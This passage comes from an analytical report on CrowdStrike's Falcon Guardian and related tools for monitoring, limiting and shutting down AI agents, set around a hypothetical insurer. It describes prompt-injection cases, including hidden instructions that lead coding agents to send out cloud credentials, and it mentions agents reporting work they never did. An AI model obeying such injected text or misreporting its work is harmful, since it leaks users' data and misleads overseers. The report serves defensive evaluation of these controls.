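At the time of the Pangea deal in September 2025, CrowdStrike (2025) made a similar claim, that Pangea's filters achieved "up to 99% efficacy" in under 30 milliseconds. According to a footnote, the result came from internal tests on graphics processors. CrowdStrike did not describe the test prompts, define "efficacy" or give a false alarm rate (the share of harmless prompts wrongly flagged). LiteLLM's guide gives a figure of "over 99%" for the same filters. Both figures can't be accurate for the same test, because "up to 99%" sets a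 maximum that "over 99%" exceeds.

The speed of each check matters more for an agent than for a chatbot, whose users are used to waiting a few seconds. If an agent makes 500 calls and each check takes 100 milliseconds, the checks take 50 seconds in total.

The missing false alarm rate is a bigger problem, because two filters with the same detection rate can produce very different numbers of false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the insurer's staff and programs send 1,000,000 prompts in a month, of which 100 are attacks. A filter that detects 99 per cent of attacks catches 99 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless prompts, it produces about 10,000 false alarms, and only about one alert in a hundred is a real attack. An analyst who spent two minutes on each alert would need more than 330 hours. A filter with the same detection rate but a false alarm rate of 0.01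 per cent would produce about 100 false alarms, and roughly half its alerts would be real.

"Efficacy" could even mean the share of all prompts that the filter classifies correctly. In that case, a filter that never flagged anything would score 99.99 per cent on the insurer's prompts despite missing every attack.

Unit 42, the research team of CrowdStrike's rival Palo Alto Networks, tested filters on several AI platforms and found that they let some attacks through and often flagged harmless requests to review code. Coding agents make such requests constantly, so the insurer's programmers would soon notice a filter that wrongly flagged them.

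### Combining filters with other controls

No published result suggests that filtering can remove prompt injection altogether. Michael Sentonas, CrowdStrike's president, called prompt injection "a frontier security problem" when AIDR went on sale. NAND Research says Guardian covers more than 200 known techniques, up from AIDR's 180, and SecurityWeek reported that Pangea planned to add new ones as they emerged. Customers may be exposed to a new technique until it is added, so the insurer should expect some attacks to get through.

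CrowdStrike inspects prompts in several places and combines the filters with other controls, such as the Falcon sensor's record of what an agent does on the computer. Inspecting prompts in several places helps when a prompt bypasses one of them, but helps much less when a filter checks an attack and fails to detect it, because another filter that uses the same detection method will probably miss it too.

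Limits on access can protect data even when a filter misses the attack. CrowdStrike has connected its gateway to its Agentic Identity Provider service, which controls which company resources each agent can reach. If the policyholders' assistant can open only the claims of the customer it is serving, the hidden line in the letter can't make it reveal anyone else's. The insurer's developers can build that limit into the assistant themselves, whichever filter the company buys.

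## Finding, limiting and stopping AI agents

Unapproved agents can turn up on laptops as easily as unapproved AI services do in the cloud, so Falcon Guardian starts by finding the agents on the company's endpoints.

### From discovery to alert

If a programmer at the insurer installs Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a fault in the policyholders' assistant, the Falcon sensor on his laptop detects the agent and adds it to an inventory with his name and the agent's security status. CrowdStrike (2026) says the inventory includes dormant agents, so an administrator can also find agents that people no longer use. Guardian also lists the MCP servers and skills in use. A skill is a set of instructions an agent can load for a particular task.

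CrowdStrike has given conflicting accounts of whether Guardian finds agents on Linux. It listed only Windows and macOS in its launch press release but added Linux in a blog post the same day. Its product page, updated after its November conference, lists Linux as "coming soon". Unless CrowdStrike confirms otherwise, the insurer should assume that Guardian doesn't yet find agents on the insurer's Linux servers.

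The administrator then decides whether programmers may use Claude Code. Guardian's access controls let her approve some types of agent and block the rest from running on managed endpoints. The approval covers the program regardless of what it does, so a Claude Code session following an attacker's instructions still counts as approved. As with hooks, the controls cover only the types of agent that CrowdStrike supports.

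While the agent works, the sensor records its commands, files and network connections, as it would for any program. Those records might show that a command-line program opened a file of cloud passwords and then contacted an unfamiliar address, but they wouldn't explain why. Guardian's Agent Graph links these records to the programmer's prompt, the agent's tool calls, the skills it loaded and the account it used. An analyst could see that the programmer asked only for a bug fix, and that the agent opened the password file just after reading a web page. That sequence suggests prompt injection rather than a dishonest programmer.

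CrowdStrike links agents' behaviour to endpoint records, which NAND Research considers its clearest advantage over rivals that work mainly on the network or in the cloud. This link is available only for supported agents.

When Guardian detects an attack, it raises an alert and reconstructs the agent's session. An analyst can then search for other agents affected by the same attack and block the harmful behaviour on all of them. An insurer with no night shift can pay CrowdStrike's threat hunters to look for attacks that automatic detection has missed. The hunters have covered agents since Guardian's launch, but only for customers who also subscribe to Falcon Adversary OverWatch Cross-Domain.

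### The 18,000 agents and two demonstrations

In August 2026 a Fortune 500 company switched on agent discovery and found 18,000 AI agents active on its endpoints, though it had approved only 300. The agents it found included Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Cursor and Kiro. CrowdStrike's president, Michael Sentonas, opened his presentation of Guardian with this case, according to *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running* (Columbus, 2026).

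CrowdStrike would not tell Columbus how many of the other 17,700 were shadow AI. The security team may have known about some of them and tolerated them without formally approving them. The two figures may also count different things. If 6,000 programmers each had the same three agents, the sensor might report 18,000 agents, but the company would have only three products to review. The case is good evidence that the sensor can find far more agents than a company has on its official list, but it doesn't show how many the sensor misses.

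CrowdStrike has also told investors that companies have roughly 90 agents per employee, citing outside research it did not identify. At that ratio, a company with 18,000 agents would have 200 employees, far too few for the Fortune 500. The ratio may include agents in cloud and SaaS systems that the endpoint count leaves out. Without a definition of what was counted, neither number helps the insurer estimate how many agents it has.

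Columbus also describes two demonstrations from the September conference. In the first, an engineer's Claude Code agent read a public discussion page containing a hidden instruction to send out the engineer's cloud credentials. The sensor blocked the transfer, and a search of Falcon's records found 12 other agents that had used the same malicious skill. In the second, the agent installed a plug-in that stole credentials whenever the agent used a tool. A filter that read only prompts would have missed this theft because nobody had manipulated the model, but CrowdStrike said the sensor caught it.

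The second demonstration makes a sound case for monitoring actions as well as prompts. But CrowdStrike staged both attacks and knew what its sensor had to catch. Neither demonstration gives a detection rate or shows how often the sensor would block a programmer's legitimate transfer.

### Giving agents their own permissions

The programmer's account can open the claims database because he once repaired it. If Claude Code runs under his account, it can open the database too, although it needs access only to the assistant's code. The agent's actions may then appear in activity logs as the programmer's. Sentonas told the conference that most agents have more access than they need and too many inherit a person's permissions.

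CJ Moses, Amazon's chief information security officer, said at the same event that an agent's scope "should never be more than the individual that is operating it". That is a sensible upper limit, but it would still allow an agent to have all of the programmer's permissions, so the insurer needs a narrower limit based on the task.

In June 2026 CrowdStrike (2026) announced Continuous Identity for AI Agents, which uses technology from SGNL, a company it had recently bought. The service gives each agent its own identity under SPIFFE, an open standard that lets programs prove their identity cryptographically instead of with a fixed password or key. Each time an agent tries to act, the service checks who owns the agent, who is calling it and how risky the caller's device is. It grants access when the agent needs it and withdraws it afterwards. If the agent passes part of its work to a second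 agent, the service keeps track of which person they are both working for.

At the insurer, the service could let the programmer's agent open the assistant's code but not the claims database. It could block access to both if the sensor found malware on his laptop. The service can also withdraw access when CrowdStrike's prompt inspection detects an attempt to manipulate the agent.

Someone at the insurer still has to decide what each agent needs. An agent allowed to read the whole claims database for five minutes can copy much of it. The service also can't protect a system that doesn't check access with it. If the programmer has saved a database password in a file on his laptop, an agent that finds it may be able to log in directly.

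On 2 September CrowdStrike announced its agentic identity provider, a service that registers agents and issues their credentials. In a demonstration Columbus describes, Guardian found an engineer's Claude agent and registered it without anyone filling in a form. Automatic registration saves work and gives investigators a record of the agent, but the insurer shouldn't treat registration as approval. CrowdStrike gave no general availability date when it announced Continuous Identity, and Columbus reports none for the identity provider.

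### Detecting unusual behaviour

A programmer's approved AI agent might start reading personnel files one night. The programmer's account has permission to open them, so the agent has broken no rule. Alspach reports that AJ Shipley, CrowdStrike's chief product officer, called this "the hardest case".

In November, CrowdStrike announced Agent Insider Threat Detection as part of Falcon Next-Gen SIEM. The software learns how each agent and the person behind it normally behave, and raises an alert when the agent departs from that baseline. If a programmer's agent has only ever opened software projects, for example, opening personnel files should raise an alert. CrowdStrike's product page still lists these baselines as "coming soon".

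Baselines may suit coding agents less well than people. A claims handler does similar work every week, while a programmer may give an agent a different task each morning. A new version of the model can also change an agent's behavior overnight. If an agent has been reading personnel files since its first day, the software may treat this as normal. CrowdStrike has not published a false alarm rate for the feature or said how long the feature needs to learn an agent's normal behavior.

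### What Fiddler AI would add

The Agent Graph can show that an agent deleted a folder after a certain prompt, but it may not show why the agent deleted the folder instead of repairing it. Fiddler AI, which CrowdStrike has agreed to buy, sells software for investigating such decisions. Kurtz calls it a "flight recorder" for agents, and CrowdStrike plans to base a new product, Falcon Observe, on it.

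Developers use Fiddler's software to test an agent before launch. Deutscher reports that the software can try different models and settings to find the combination with the least risk. If the agent still breaks a rule, developers can review its steps and look for the one that went wrong. After launch, Fiddler's own models filter harmful prompts and outputs. The company says this filtering adds less than 80 milliseconds to each request.

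CrowdStrike also wants to use Fiddler to catch failures that involve no attacker, such as an agent reporting work it never did. The Falcon sensor is poorly suited to this because a false report looks like any other text file. An insurer may also need records of its agents' decisions for auditors or regulators. Those auditors and regulators should be cautious about the explanations in the records, because the reasons a model writes down do not always accurately describe how it reached its decision.

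The reported price is about $400 million. CrowdStrike's conference page still described Fiddler as a company it was going to acquire, and customers can't yet buy Falcon Observe.

### The AI Kill Switch

On 3 November 2026, CrowdStrike announced an AI Kill Switch for Guardian. According to the company's press release, quoted in Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026), a defender can end a rogue agent where it runs, block it from launching again and cut off its access to the corporate network. Three months before the announcement, *The Agentic Kill Switch* (Shah, 2026) had presented a similar product from the start-up Straiker.

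The version that customers could use that day did less. It cuts off access to AI models through a gateway, which can be CrowdStrike's own or another company's that the customer has connected, EconoTimes reports. CrowdStrike said it would add the power to end agents on endpoints "soon", without giving a date. In the summary of its own blog post, CrowdStrike (2026) likewise promises control over model access now and a foundation for wider containment. The product page and EconoTimes give this status for each part:

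| Action | Status after the November launch |
|---|---|
| Cut access to chosen models or providers at the gateway | Available |
| Cut access at the gateway by type of agent | "Coming soon" |
| End an agent on the endpoint | Planned, no date |
| Contain agents across cloud systems, identities, SaaS and browsers | In development |

An agent that loses its model can't choose its next action, so the live version should stop most agents fairly quickly. But the agent program stays on the laptop, and a command it has already started may still finish. The switch also has no effect on an agent that connects directly to its model's supplier or uses a model on the laptop. The insurer would have to route its agents through the gateway before an emergency.

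It is less clear whether the switch can stop one agent without stopping others. Shipley told reporters that a person could use it "with surgical precision" or shut down all AI. In an interview for *CrowdStrike launches AI kill switch that it says can stop internal agents* (Subin, 2026), Daniel Bernard, CrowdStrike's chief business officer, described ending an agent as "very binary". EconoTimes describes the live version as cutting off an individual agent, but CrowdStrike's product page mentions only "designated AI models and providers". If the page is right, the administrator who cuts off a Claude model to stop one coding agent may also stop every other agent that reaches the model through the gateway, including the policyholders' assistant if it uses that model.

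Until CrowdStrike releases endpoint termination, the administrator could withdraw approval for Claude Code. SiliconANGLE reports that Guardian shuts down agents that security teams have not approved, so this should stop the agent, though it might stop her colleagues' agents as well. She could also use CrowdStrike's existing endpoint controls to isolate the whole laptop from the network. The agent could still damage local files, but it could no longer send them anywhere.

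CrowdStrike leaves the decision to an authorised administrator, who has to cut the agent off and later restore its access. Guardian records each action for auditors. Kurtz argues that this keeps customers in control of the agents they deploy, and Shipley says the administrator will have the context to make an informed choice. Manual control also makes practical sense, because an automatic switch that reacted to a false alarm could stop the assistant while hundreds of policyholders were using it. But an agent can send out a file in seconds, before anyone has read the alert, so the insurer still needs the sensor to block the clearest cases automatically.

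Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called the switch "an emergency brake, not a rewind button". It may prevent further actions, but it can't recall a message, reverse a payment or make leaked data secret again. She added that its value depends on how soon someone notices the abnormal behaviour, which systems the switch covers, and whether the attacker has also compromised the security software. Any kill switch has the same inability to undo past actions, so the insurer would need backups and a plan for telling customers about a leak whichever one it bought. Her point about coverage matters especially for CrowdStrike's switch, because the live version covers so little.

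The Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require AI companies to be able to shut down, slow or suspend their models. CrowdStrike's switch only cuts off a customer's own access to those models.

### The case for control on the endpoint

CrowdStrike's main argument for Guardian is that the endpoint is "the only enforcement point with complete execution visibility". This is largely right for the programmer's laptop. Whatever the agent has read, it needs the operating system to open a file or run a command, and the sensor can record and block the action. Kurtz told Columbus that the customers who helped design Guardian already had the sensor and did not want to install another program.

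The argument is much weaker for agents on a SaaS supplier's servers or a contractor's laptop, where the insurer has no sensor. Kurtz said it also applies to cloud systems, because agents run there too. This is true of servers the insurer controls, but CrowdStrike's product page still lists agent discovery across cloud systems as "coming soon". In November CrowdStrike announced a link to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents in Amazon's cloud. The link should help with agents there.

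Moses wants enforcement "at the infrastructure layer, not in the agent's reasoning". The sensor meets that test because it works outside the model, so an attacker can't get around its rules by persuading the model to ignore them. A claims database that rejects requests from the programmer's agent also meets the test, and it rejects them from any computer. That makes the database the better place to start protecting the claims. Moses also warned that containers, which some teams use to confine agents, are not an adequate security boundary. His views deserve weight, although Amazon was the first company to help CrowdStrike design Guardian and so has an interest in its success.

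Few companies seem to combine such controls. In a July 2026 survey of 116 enterprises by VentureBeat, the publication Columbus writes for, 18 per cent isolated their highest-risk agents, and only 8 per cent also enforced those agents' permissions.

Andrew Obadiaru, the chief information security officer of Cobalt, which tests companies' defences, is more sceptical of products in general. "There's not a tool you can deploy," he told Columbus. An auditor can establish what a person may do with a given permission, he argued, but an agent may use the same permission in ways nobody expected. He advises companies to identify their agents first and then work out what each one can reach. Guardian's inventory could do much of the identification on Windows and macOS, but working out what agents can reach also requires someone who knows the reasons for existing permissions, such as why the programmer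 still has access to the claims database.

Relying on one sensor is also risky. Falcon needs deep access to the operating system to observe and block other programs, so a fault in Falcon can disable the whole computer. In July 2024 CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed millions of Windows computers worldwide and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals. A similar failure would stop the insurer's laptops and the agents on them. Its cloud agents would keep running, but its security staff would have no working computers from which to control them.

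A smaller mistake is more likely, such as a new rule that wrongly blocks Claude Code for every programmer in the company. The insurer can limit the damage by testing new rules and updates on a few laptops first. It should also be able to withdraw agents' permissions without relying on Falcon.
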